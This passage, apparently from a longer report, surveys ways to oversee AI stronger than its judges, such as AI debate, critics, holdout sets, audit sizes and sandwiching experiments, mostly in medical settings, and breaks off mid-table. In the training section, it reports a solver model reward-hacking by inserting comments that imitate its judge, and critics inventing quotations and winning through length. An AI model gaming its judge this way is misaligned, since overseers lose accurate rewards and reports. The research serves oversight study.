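In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well and hid nothing from the judges. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

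| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant. When a single AI argued for one of the two statements, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so debate seems to have helped where one-sided advice did not. But 57.6% accuracy after debate is still low for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply about 92 participants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the result doesn't rule out accuracy no better than chance.

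Combining several people's votes after the debate, giving more weight to confident votes, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. A hospital could therefore send a specialist the cases in which the judge remains unsure.

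Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse. Some other models improved when the researchers first instructed them to hold particular beliefs, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. If they are right, the human improvement is closer to Khan's result than it first appears. Debate could also help a physician who has never heard of a rare disease, but one who can't see a tumour on a film needs a different kind of help.

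Using several AI judges did not solve the problem. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges who were right but outvoted switched to the wrong answer in 25.8% of cases, while judges who were wrong and outvoted switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. Panels with different models and assigned personas showed the opposite pattern. Larger panels were no more accurate.

The single adviser in this study had to defend whichever statement it was assigned, as in most debate experiments. A real diagnostic AI argues for the answer it considers most likely, which is usually right, so it is harder for debate to outperform. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people with this kind of adviser, using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI answered 75% correctly. People answered 55% correctly before they consulted it and 71% afterwards, so they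 would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall, but those participants did better when the AI was wrong. These are the errors an overseer most needs to catch, although the finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

In the second experiment, ten people researched the questions online without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 people who had seen one, and their answers were independent of the AI. The group of ten is too small for a precise comparison.

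### Debate as a source of training rewards

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers more accurately. The stronger model wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle. Another copy of that model acted as critic and wrote whether it agreed with the answer and why. The weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so any benefit from debate had to come from better checking.

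Adding a critic to challenge the stronger model's defence of its answer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

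The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital could test both conditions on old cases with biopsy results before relying on a critic.

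A single critique gave nearly all of the improvement in label accuracy, so skipping the later rounds of argument makes the method much less work.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

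Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). It inserted comments into its solutions that were written to look like the judge's, and 30% of the way through training it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
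| Weaker judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last. The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, so a weaker judge can train a model to outperform it. The gain in peak accuracy was small. The stability is more useful, because a developer without ground truth can't see when accuracy starts to fall and could stop at the peak only by luck.

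The critic did not reliably help the judge reach the truth either. When its critiques had no word limit, they kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Adding a round in which the solver could reply helped in that case, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge by default.

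All of this work was in mathematics, where every problem has a definite right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones in subjective areas, which would include much legal advice.

### Resolving the disagreement instead

Jiang and colleagues suspected that weak judges can't settle disputes between two experts, so they had the models try to agree with each other. Each model looks for the specific point on which the disagreement depends, and may adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and decides.

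They used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed. The figures average two pairs of models and two weak judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Each model argues separately, without a reply | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always following the better model of the pair | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two models was right on each question, so picking at random would have given 50% accuracy. The debates gave these judges two answers to choose from but did not help them choose. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with the new method.

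Resolving the disagreement worked better mainly because the models settled the question themselves. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. This is useful to a hospital that wants more accurate answers from two AI systems, but the judge hardly supervised them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. They also found many cases in which a model was talked out of a correct initial answer. Two diagnostic AIs that learned from similar radiologists could agree on the same wrong diagnosis from the start, leaving no disagreement to resolve.

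### Critiques, weak-to-strong training and AI judges

An AI critic can also help a person without a full debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes made up problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise. Whether the method still works with more capable AI depends on which effect is stronger.

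Weak-to-strong training doesn't try to improve the weak judge's labels. It trains a strong model on them and relies on what the model already knows to correct some of the mistakes. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023. They measured it by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

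Suppose radiologists are right on 88% of films, an AI trained on their labels on 92%, and the same AI trained on biopsy results on 96%. Training on the radiologists' labels then recovers 4 of the 8 percentage points between the radiologists and the biopsy-trained AI, so the share recovered is 50%. In one of OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor. Like other training on radiologists' labels, the method should correct scattered mistakes better than mistakes the radiologists share. A hospital also can't calculate the share recovered without correct labels for at least some films.

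An AI can also do the judging. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained AI judges to find errors in AI-written medical text, such as summaries of X-ray reports. Their method, MedVAL, needs no labels from physicians. One model writes a text and a second version with deliberate errors of a chosen severity. Another model grades both, and the training set includes only the examples where its grades are close to the intended severity.

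Ten models were tested on 840 texts that twelve physicians had assessed. Training raised the models' average F1 score from 66% to 83% for separating safe texts from unsafe ones, but only from 37% to 51% for sorting texts into four levels of risk. On texts that several physicians had assessed, the best result was statistically no worse than a single physician's.

MedVAL mostly checks whether a text is consistent with its source. If an X-ray report misses a tumour and the summary repeats the report accurately, the summary should pass. Selecting the training examples also tends to remove errors the grading model can't detect, so the trained judge gets little practice finding them. As with MedCalc-Bench, the evidence that MedVAL works came from physicians who could still do the task themselves.

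### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

Hospitals are more likely to ask a physician to approve an AI's work than to judge a debate. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. g-AMIE must not give patients individual medical advice, so that a physician stays in charge. It writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for another consultation.

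Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients under the same rules. The reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had written each note. After review, the first-listed diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the AI's cases, 53.3% of the physicians' and 63.3% of the other group's. The clinicians' figures probably underestimate their ability, because they don't normally work this way.

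The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). In many cases there was little to improve because the AI was already right. But the reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections needed changes likely to matter clinically, so they often couldn't tell which parts to leave alone.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. A hospital could save a lot of time this way and still have a physician accountable for each decision. But in this experiment, the review did more harm than good as a check on the AI's diagnoses. If the approved notes were used as labels, the AI would also have influenced them, because the reviewers saw its proposed diagnosis from the start.

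### Whether professional work meets the conditions

Debate needs claims that the judge can check, and many professional questions contain some. A general doctor can measure a nodule, look up a blood test, or confirm that a patient took a drug before a rash appeared. A lawyer can read the clause that a model quotes. Other questions depend on an expert's impression, such as whether a shadow looks malignant or whether a court is likely to find a witness credible. An AI can give reasons for its impression, but a weaker judge cannot test them.

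Judges also have little time. A debate in the study by Carro and colleagues has six arguments of up to 100 words each. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes up to two and a half minutes, before the judge has checked anything. The radiologist in the earlier example had one minute per film. A single critique would take about 25 seconds, so it is more realistic for routine work. A full debate could be worth the time for a patient who may need major surgery, or for the few documents that could decide a lawsuit.

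The judge must also have enough skill to do the check. The results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that very weak judges gain little from a debate, and a profession whose members no longer practise without AI may produce such judges. Debate could still lower the skill required, since measuring a nodule is easier than recognising one. But someone has to know that growth matters and that a nodule should be measured across its widest part.

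Patients can already use two experts in a simpler way, by asking for a second opinion. The second doctor has no incentive to disagree with the first and can form an opinion independently. If the two disagree, though, the patient has two confident experts and no way to choose between them. A debate would make each respond to the other's reasons. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, weak judges did better with two separate arguments than with a debate. Elasky and colleagues found that a second adviser who also defended its own answer did not make up for the lack of a critic. Which method works better probably depends on whether the judge can check the objections. In either case, a second opinion from a copy of the same AI is of little use, because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

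Litigation is the closest existing institution to debate. In a malpractice trial, jurors who could not treat the patient themselves hear opposing medical experts and decide whether the physician met the standard of care. Courts have rules that address several problems found in debate experiments. The parties usually have to disclose relevant documents, so one side can't easily win by hiding an old scan. Lawyers can cross-examine witnesses, and a judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Witnesses can also be prosecuted for lying under oath, while the only penalty for a dishonest model is losing its reward if the judge notices.

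These protections take months and cost far more than reading a scan. One side in a lawsuit may also have much better lawyers, while AI debate gives both sides equally capable models. The long history of trials is weak evidence that the method finds the truth, because courts rarely get an independent answer to compare with their verdicts. AI debate is easier to test, since researchers can run it on thousands of questions with known answers.

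Courts also try to choose jurors who have not made up their minds. A radiologist who has seen the AI's diagnosis is more like a juror who has been told which side usually wins. Recchia and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge would start without an opinion and not know which answer the AI favours. A hospital could get closer to this by showing the radiologist the arguments for both diagnoses in random order and revealing the AI's choice only after she has recorded hers.

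## Keeping a sample of cases free of AI

A hospital can also handle some cases without the AI, so that the data from those cases stay independent of it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how to do this for risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of some medical event. Doctors treat a random group of patients, the holdout set, without seeing their risk scores, and developers retrain the model only on data from that group.

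### How a holdout set works

The main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it only to women who are likely enough to need it. The ASPRE score, which is based on measurements from early pregnancy, helps them decide.

If the score works, women with high scores take aspirin and fewer of them develop pre-eclampsia, so a new score trained on their records would underestimate the risk. A holdout set avoids this in four steps:

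1. Shortly before an update is due, the hospital randomly selects some of the women who come for their first scan.
2. Nobody calculates a score for these women. Their doctors follow the best practice that would apply if the score did not exist, and can still prescribe aspirin.
3. The hospital records each woman's risk factors and whether she develops pre-eclampsia.
4. Developers train the new score on these records alone, and doctors use it for everyone outside the next holdout set.

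The hospital can't replace the AI-free sample with women who got a score but no aspirin. Most of them had low scores, so their records show little about women at high risk.

### Choosing the size

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate, but more patients have to go without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

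N is the number of patients, and n is the number in the holdout set. The hospital chooses what to minimise, such as cases of pre-eclampsia. k₁ is the average of that quantity per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average per patient with a score trained on n people. The holdout set is the best size when holding out one more patient would add as much to the total as her data would remove by improving the score for everyone else.

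Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score and a determines how much limited data adds to that cost. The best holdout size is then √(aN/(k₁ − c)). A population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large, so a national health service could hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital.

For pre-eclampsia, they consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per update. Their two estimation methods give best set sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, each about 3% of the pregnancies. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases is nearly the same for both (8,172 and 8,164), so the choice between the two sizes matters little. They advise choosing a set that is too large over one that is too small, because the expected number of cases can rise much faster if the set is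 too small. They had no access to the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves as the set grows.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm. They give two values for the risk of pre-eclampsia without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, so the smaller holdout set would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if those women had been scored. If nobody had a score, there would be roughly 600 to 1,200 more cases among the 400,000 pregnancies.

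They also prove that the holdout method eventually beats both keeping the old score and retraining on everyone, assuming that the true risks keep changing and that a more accurate score leads to better care. The excess cost of those two methods grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N. With a holdout set it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean only four times the excess cost.

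A holdout set is less useful when the label is a radiologist's opinion. It keeps the AI from influencing her, but she is still a weaker reader than the AI. Using AI on all her other cases may also have made her worse at reading without it. And a small random sample contains few cases of rare diseases. If a hospital takes 10,000 films a year, 10 of which show a rare condition, a 3% holdout set has only a 26% chance of including any of them.

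### Whether withholding the AI is acceptable

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, contrast holdout sets with clinical trials. Researchers usually justify a randomised trial by saying that the medical community does not know which treatment is better. They can't justify a holdout set this way, because if the score improves care, the held-out patients miss that benefit, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it.

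The argument for holding patients out is that every alternative also harms someone. Without an update, the score gets less accurate for all patients as the population changes. An update on data that the score has already affected may underestimate the risk of those who most need treatment. Held-out patients can still have any treatment they would otherwise have had, and their doctors still assess them. In principle, developers could instead model how the score changed each patient's treatment, but Chislett and colleagues think health systems don't yet record enough detail for that.

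Patients who volunteer for care without AI tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their cases could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. If the hospital doesn't ask for consent, it withholds a tool that patients might reasonably expect their doctors to use, and could lose their trust if they found out. A compromise is to randomise whole hospitals or regions. Everyone at one hospital then gets the same care, but that care depends on where people live, and a few hospitals may not represent the whole population.

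Whether it is acceptable to withhold a model's scores for some patients depends on how the model is used. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency admission to hospital within a year. Family doctors receive updated scores each month and weigh them alongside many other considerations, so withholding some would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set arguable for SPARRA but a "gross violation" of research ethics for the sepsis model, even with consent. The method is hardest to use where withholding a score is most dangerous. Inaccurate scores are also most dangerous in those cases, so clean data would be most valuable there.

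Withholding an AI may also be negligent once using it is the standard of care. Suppose an AI prevents one missed cancer per 1,000 patients. A holdout set of 10,000 would then lead to about ten more missed cancers, and each of those patients could show that the hospital had the AI and chose not to use it. The data's value to later patients might not help the hospital's defense, because a negligence case is about the care that one patient received. Informed consent might reduce the legal risk, but it would make the sample less representative.

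### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A milder design gives every patient the benefit of the AI. The radiologist reads the film without the AI and records her answer, which the software locks. It then shows her the AI's answer, and she can change her mind before anyone acts on the diagnosis. The hospital keeps both of her answers, but uses only the first as an independent label.

De Almeida and colleagues propose something close to this for radiology. The AI would act as a second reader, and software would prompt radiologists to label a small random subset of cases. They think AI companies should pay for the extra work. They wrote in 2025 that no commercial medical AI system included continuous validation.

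The main drawback is the extra time this takes. If the radiologist who has one minute for each of 300 films a day reads 15 of them alone first, at five minutes each, her day gets an hour longer. Doing this for every film would use up most of the time the AI saves.

A radiologist's first answer may also be less careful if she knows that the AI will catch her mistakes, because she has less reason to search for a faint shadow. The hospital could compare her first answers with later biopsies to see whether they were getting worse. But a permanent record of those answers may make her uneasy, because a lawyer could use it to show that she had the right diagnosis and abandoned it when she saw the AI's.

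Having doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's cannot replace a holdout set when the outcome depends on treatment. A doctor could write down her estimate of a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, then see a high score from the AI and prescribe aspirin. Her estimate would be independent of the score, but the outcome would still be affected by it, because aspirin lowers the risk. When the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, the AI's answer can't change what is on the scan, so recording an answer first is usually enough, and it is much easier to defend than a holdout set.

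### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that its AI is wrong on no more than 1% of films. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n films is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 films. So if the hospital checks about 300 films and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The sample needed is roughly 3/p, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 films with no errors.

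The hospital needs more films if it wants to allow for an error or two:

| Errors the hospital allows | Films needed to rule out more than 1% | Films needed to rule out more than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

It has to choose the row in advance. If it started with 300 films and added more each time it found an error, it would pass too many bad systems. The smallest audit also fails many good systems. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 films without an error.

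These numbers apply to errors of all kinds. Showing that the AI misses no more than 1% of cancers takes about 300 patients with cancer. If 1 in 100 people screened has cancer, a random sample would need about 30,000 films to include 300 cancers. It would be more practical to start from 300 confirmed cancers and look up the AI's result for each patient's earlier film, although this covers only cancers that someone eventually found.

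Detecting a sudden failure takes far fewer cases. In the earlier example of a hospital with a new scanner, the records showed only a small rise in disagreement when the AI's error rate quadrupled. If radiologists had read 300 randomly chosen films without seeing the AI's answers, they would have disagreed with it on about 47 before the change and 82 after. The hospital would have known that something was wrong before it worked out who was right about each film.

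### When the auditor is wrong

To measure the AI's error rate, though, someone has to settle the disagreements. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of films and the radiologist auditing it is wrong on 12%, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 38 of 300 films, and the AI will be wrong on fewer than three of those. If the hospital counted every disagreement as an AI error, it would report an error rate of almost 13%.

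The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If it misread 1 film in 1,000, an audit of 3,000 films would produce about 360 disagreements, and again fewer than three would be AI errors. If a senior radiologist settled these disagreements and was wrong 2% of the time, she would blame the AI for about seven errors it hadn't made. The hospital therefore needs biopsies, follow-up or several expert opinions to settle the disputed cases. Adjudicators should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the AI.

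The auditor will also miss some of the AI's errors because she makes the same mistakes. If she notices a share s of them, the hospital needs about 3/(p × s) films. For a 1% limit, that is about 340 films if she notices 88% of the errors and 600 if she notices half. The hospital can estimate s only by checking some of the cases on which she and the AI agree.

### The remedies that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau considered

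Froomkin and colleagues call a control group that gets no AI "likely a non-starter", because its members would get worse care. They also doubted that anyone could decide how large it should be or how long it should last. Research on holdout sets offers a reasonable way to choose the size, at least for risk scores. But there is no end date, since the hospital needs a new holdout set for every update.

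They also considered having separate AI systems check one another. In one version, each system learns from a different part of the population, and the systems periodically share what they learn. This would make their errors more independent, but each would have less data and would probably be less accurate. In another, systems with different designs learn from the same data and are combined, much as weather forecasters combine several hurricane models. That could improve accuracy and would flag cases where the systems disagree. But if they all learned from the same radiologists, they would probably share many of those radiologists' mistakes.

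Competing systems also have to exist. High development costs favour one dominant supplier, and a company with exclusive access to patient data can keep rivals out. Froomkin and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually have to make companies license their data to competitors.

AI companies might instead employ their own doctors to label new data, since they need the labels. Froomkin and colleagues are sceptical. MRI scanners last more than 11 years on average, so a company might have to pay specialists for years before a new type of scanner required their work. The doctors would also need practice, which would be hard to get if patients preferred the machine. They could get some by diagnosing the same cases as the AI and comparing answers, but good doctors may not want a career without patients. A study of robotic surgery found that only a minority of trainees became competent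 when the robot left them little to do. Company doctors would also be auditing their employer's product, so their labels would not replace an outside check.

A tax on medical AI could instead pay for a public corps of expert radiologists, perhaps spread among teaching hospitals. They would monitor AI systems, do research and label images from new scanners. Froomkin and colleagues find the idea attractive but think it would be hard to decide how many experts to employ. The audits would need few of them. At five minutes a film, 3,000 films take 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work for one radiologist. The corps would probably have to be much larger than the audits require, to train successors and keep everyone in practice.

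They would change the law so that the standard of care requires both an AI and meaningful review by a physician. They prefer this to a narrower rule that would excuse doctors for overruling the AI unless they were grossly negligent, because that rule might encourage too many overrides. They admit that their proposal would give up much of the savings from AI, that "meaningful" is vague, and that the change might still not produce enough good training data.

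The last of these problems looks serious, because more thorough review would give developers more useful corrections but patients worse diagnoses. In the earlier example, where radiologists accept 80% of a better AI's answers unchecked, they would correct about 9 of its errors per 1,000 films and overrule 23 of its correct answers. If the law made them review every film as carefully as they would without the AI, and their answer was final, they would correct 44 errors and introduce 114 new ones.

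A legal duty would work better if it didn't let the less accurate reader make the final decision. The law could require physicians to record an independent answer for a random sample of cases, and require hospitals to get further evidence whenever that answer differed from the AI's. Developers would get independent labels, and fewer patients would be harmed by physicians wrongly overriding the AI. Courts would also have a clearer test than whether a review had been "meaningful".

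### Tagging records by origin

Independent labels are of little use if developers can't find them among millions of others. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes software that would work in three stages:

- When a doctor includes an AI's suggestion in a record, the software tags the entry as AI-influenced. The tag gives the version of the AI, how confident it was and whether the doctor changed the suggestion.
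- The software tracks the share of AI-influenced entries in the data for the next round of training.
- If the share passes a limit, automatic retraining stops until someone has checked whether the AI is reinforcing its own errors.

Stummer suggests 15% as a first limit but has not tested it, and as of April 2026 knew of no system in production use. Record software may not show where an entry came from, and doctors may see the tags as surveillance.

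The right limit on AI-influenced labels depends on the error. In the earlier example, the AI always misses a rare condition. Radiologists label it correctly 70% of the time on their own, but only 14% of the time when they see the AI's answer. If 15% of the labels in the training data are AI-influenced, about 62% of all labels for the condition are right, so a model that learns the majority answer would still recognise it. The AI-influenced share could rise to about 36% before most of the labels were wrong. For a condition that radiologists recognise only half the time on their own, any AI-influenced labels would make most of the labels wrong.

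Tagging only the suggestions that doctors adopt would miss an important kind of influence. If the AI finds nothing on a film and the radiologist therefore doesn't mention a tumour, there may be no suggestion to tag. It would be safer to record whether the AI's answer was visible before the radiologist gave hers. But in a department that uses AI on every film, all the labels would then count as AI-influenced and retraining would stop at once. The department could restart it only with labels from a holdout set, from answers that doctors recorded before seeing the AI's, or from outcomes.

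### What regulators require

US rules do not yet settle how companies should check medical AI once it is in use. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

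The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies and hospitals how they monitor AI devices and how they balance expert review with automated checks. It noted that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will perform as conditions change. The request proposed no rules.

In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices and again asked for views on monitoring (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Katten (2026), companies might have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath a device as well as their own. A change to the underlying model could make an earlier audit out of date. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice.

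None of these documents sets a binding requirement for independent labels. A company could monitor how often doctors accept its AI's answers and report excellent results, even if the doctors were accepting its mistakes.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning in use, providers will also have to take measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Neither law specifically requires labels from people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

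In 2023 Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote that the EU treated each update of a risk score as a new product needing approval, while the US was moving towards letting developers update without seeking approval each time. They warned that the American approach could let errors caused by retraining go unnoticed. But an approval review might miss those errors too if the company tested the update on labels that the old version had influenced.

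Hospitals are wary of the work involved. The American Hospital Association, quoted by the trade magazine 24x7, told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". At five minutes a film, reading 300 films independently would take 25 hours, plus the time to settle about 40 disagreements. A large hospital could do that every year for each of its main AI systems. A small one with a single radiologist might need the AI's manufacturer to pay for the audit, or might need to share it with other hospitals that use the same system on similar patients and equipment.

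## How closely the professional case matches the oversight of advanced AI

Radiologists who audit an AI that reads medical images better than they do face a small version of a problem that AI safety researchers expect in many other kinds of work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed practicing on such small versions. Researchers would learn to supervise existing models that were "narrowly superhuman", meaning better than some group of people at a particular task, instead of waiting for AI that outperforms everyone.

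Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had learned from a lot of medical text and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of a text, so it tended to answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less medicine than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell they had succeeded.

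The proposal was meant for tasks that no simple rule can score. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to judge its moves. By the same standard, an AI that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit is a better test case than one that reads mammograms, because biopsies can eventually settle many disputes about mammograms.

### The three layers of a sandwich

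Cotra's proposed experiment, sandwiching, places a model between two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the layers as follows:

- **Non-experts** supervise the model. They understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the necessary knowledge. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written.
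- **The model** has most or all of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.
- **Experts** check the result at the end. They take no part in the supervision.

In the medical version, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only appropriate advice. They might ask it the same question in several ways and accept an answer only if it stays the same. Once the non-experts are satisfied, clinicians review the model's advice and compare it with the advice of a model that clinicians supervised. If the non-experts' model does worse, the researchers change the method and repeat the experiment. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the result once AI outperforms the best experts.

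Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than people without it.

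The participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Each task began with five people, but one in each group did too well without help (84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the others, and 89% compared with 49% on the stories). Leaving them out was reasonable, since someone who outperforms the model isn't a weak supervisor, but it left a very small sample of four people per task.

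Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra messages did harm. But it suggests a less encouraging explanation for people's advantage, which is that they gained much of it by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the chatbot's answer when they didn't.

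Suppose people know the answers to 40% of the questions, and the chatbot is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those they don't know. If they answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answers to the rest, they score 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%, without finding any errors by examining the chatbot's reasoning. They lose this advantage over the chatbot once it can correctly answer every question they can. A radiologist who outperforms an AI on one kind of film could improve the hospital's results in the same way without being able to supervise the AI on any other kind.

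### A sandwich with few people in it

In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from two simple ways of helping people judge a model's answers. A more recent experiment had better results, but on a task further from medicine. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who want a website but don't know enough about software to specify it. The system divides the specification into small decisions and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care", and earlier answers determine what the system asks next.

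They scored each finished specification by the share of the user's requirements it met:

| Model writing the specification | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 55.4% |

In these tests, a language model played the non-expert and another model replaced the expert judge. Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. The task also differs from diagnosis because the user's own wishes are the ground truth. A patient may know what she wants from her doctor without knowing whether she has cancer. Zhou and colleagues say the system is not intended for safety-critical work.

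They also trained the model that asks the questions. Training it only to avoid questions that users didn't care about raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards from the judge, which could compare the specification with the user's true requirements, raised it to 55.9%. Even here, most of the improvement depended on a judge with access to the right answer.

### What happens when the top layer depends on the AI

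If a profession loses its independent experts, researchers can no longer use it to test oversight methods. This is an inference from the design of sandwiching, not an experimental finding, but a calculation shows how the test could fail.

Suppose an AI misreads 50 of 1,000 films, and medical students try two methods of supervising it. Method A corrects 30 of the errors, leaving 20, and method B corrects 5, leaving 45. Neither method changes any of the AI's correct answers. Radiologists then label the films so that researchers can compare the methods. Without the AI, the radiologists are wrong on 12% of films, independently of the AI's errors.

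| Source of the labels | Apparent errors with method A | Apparent errors with method B |
|---|---|---|
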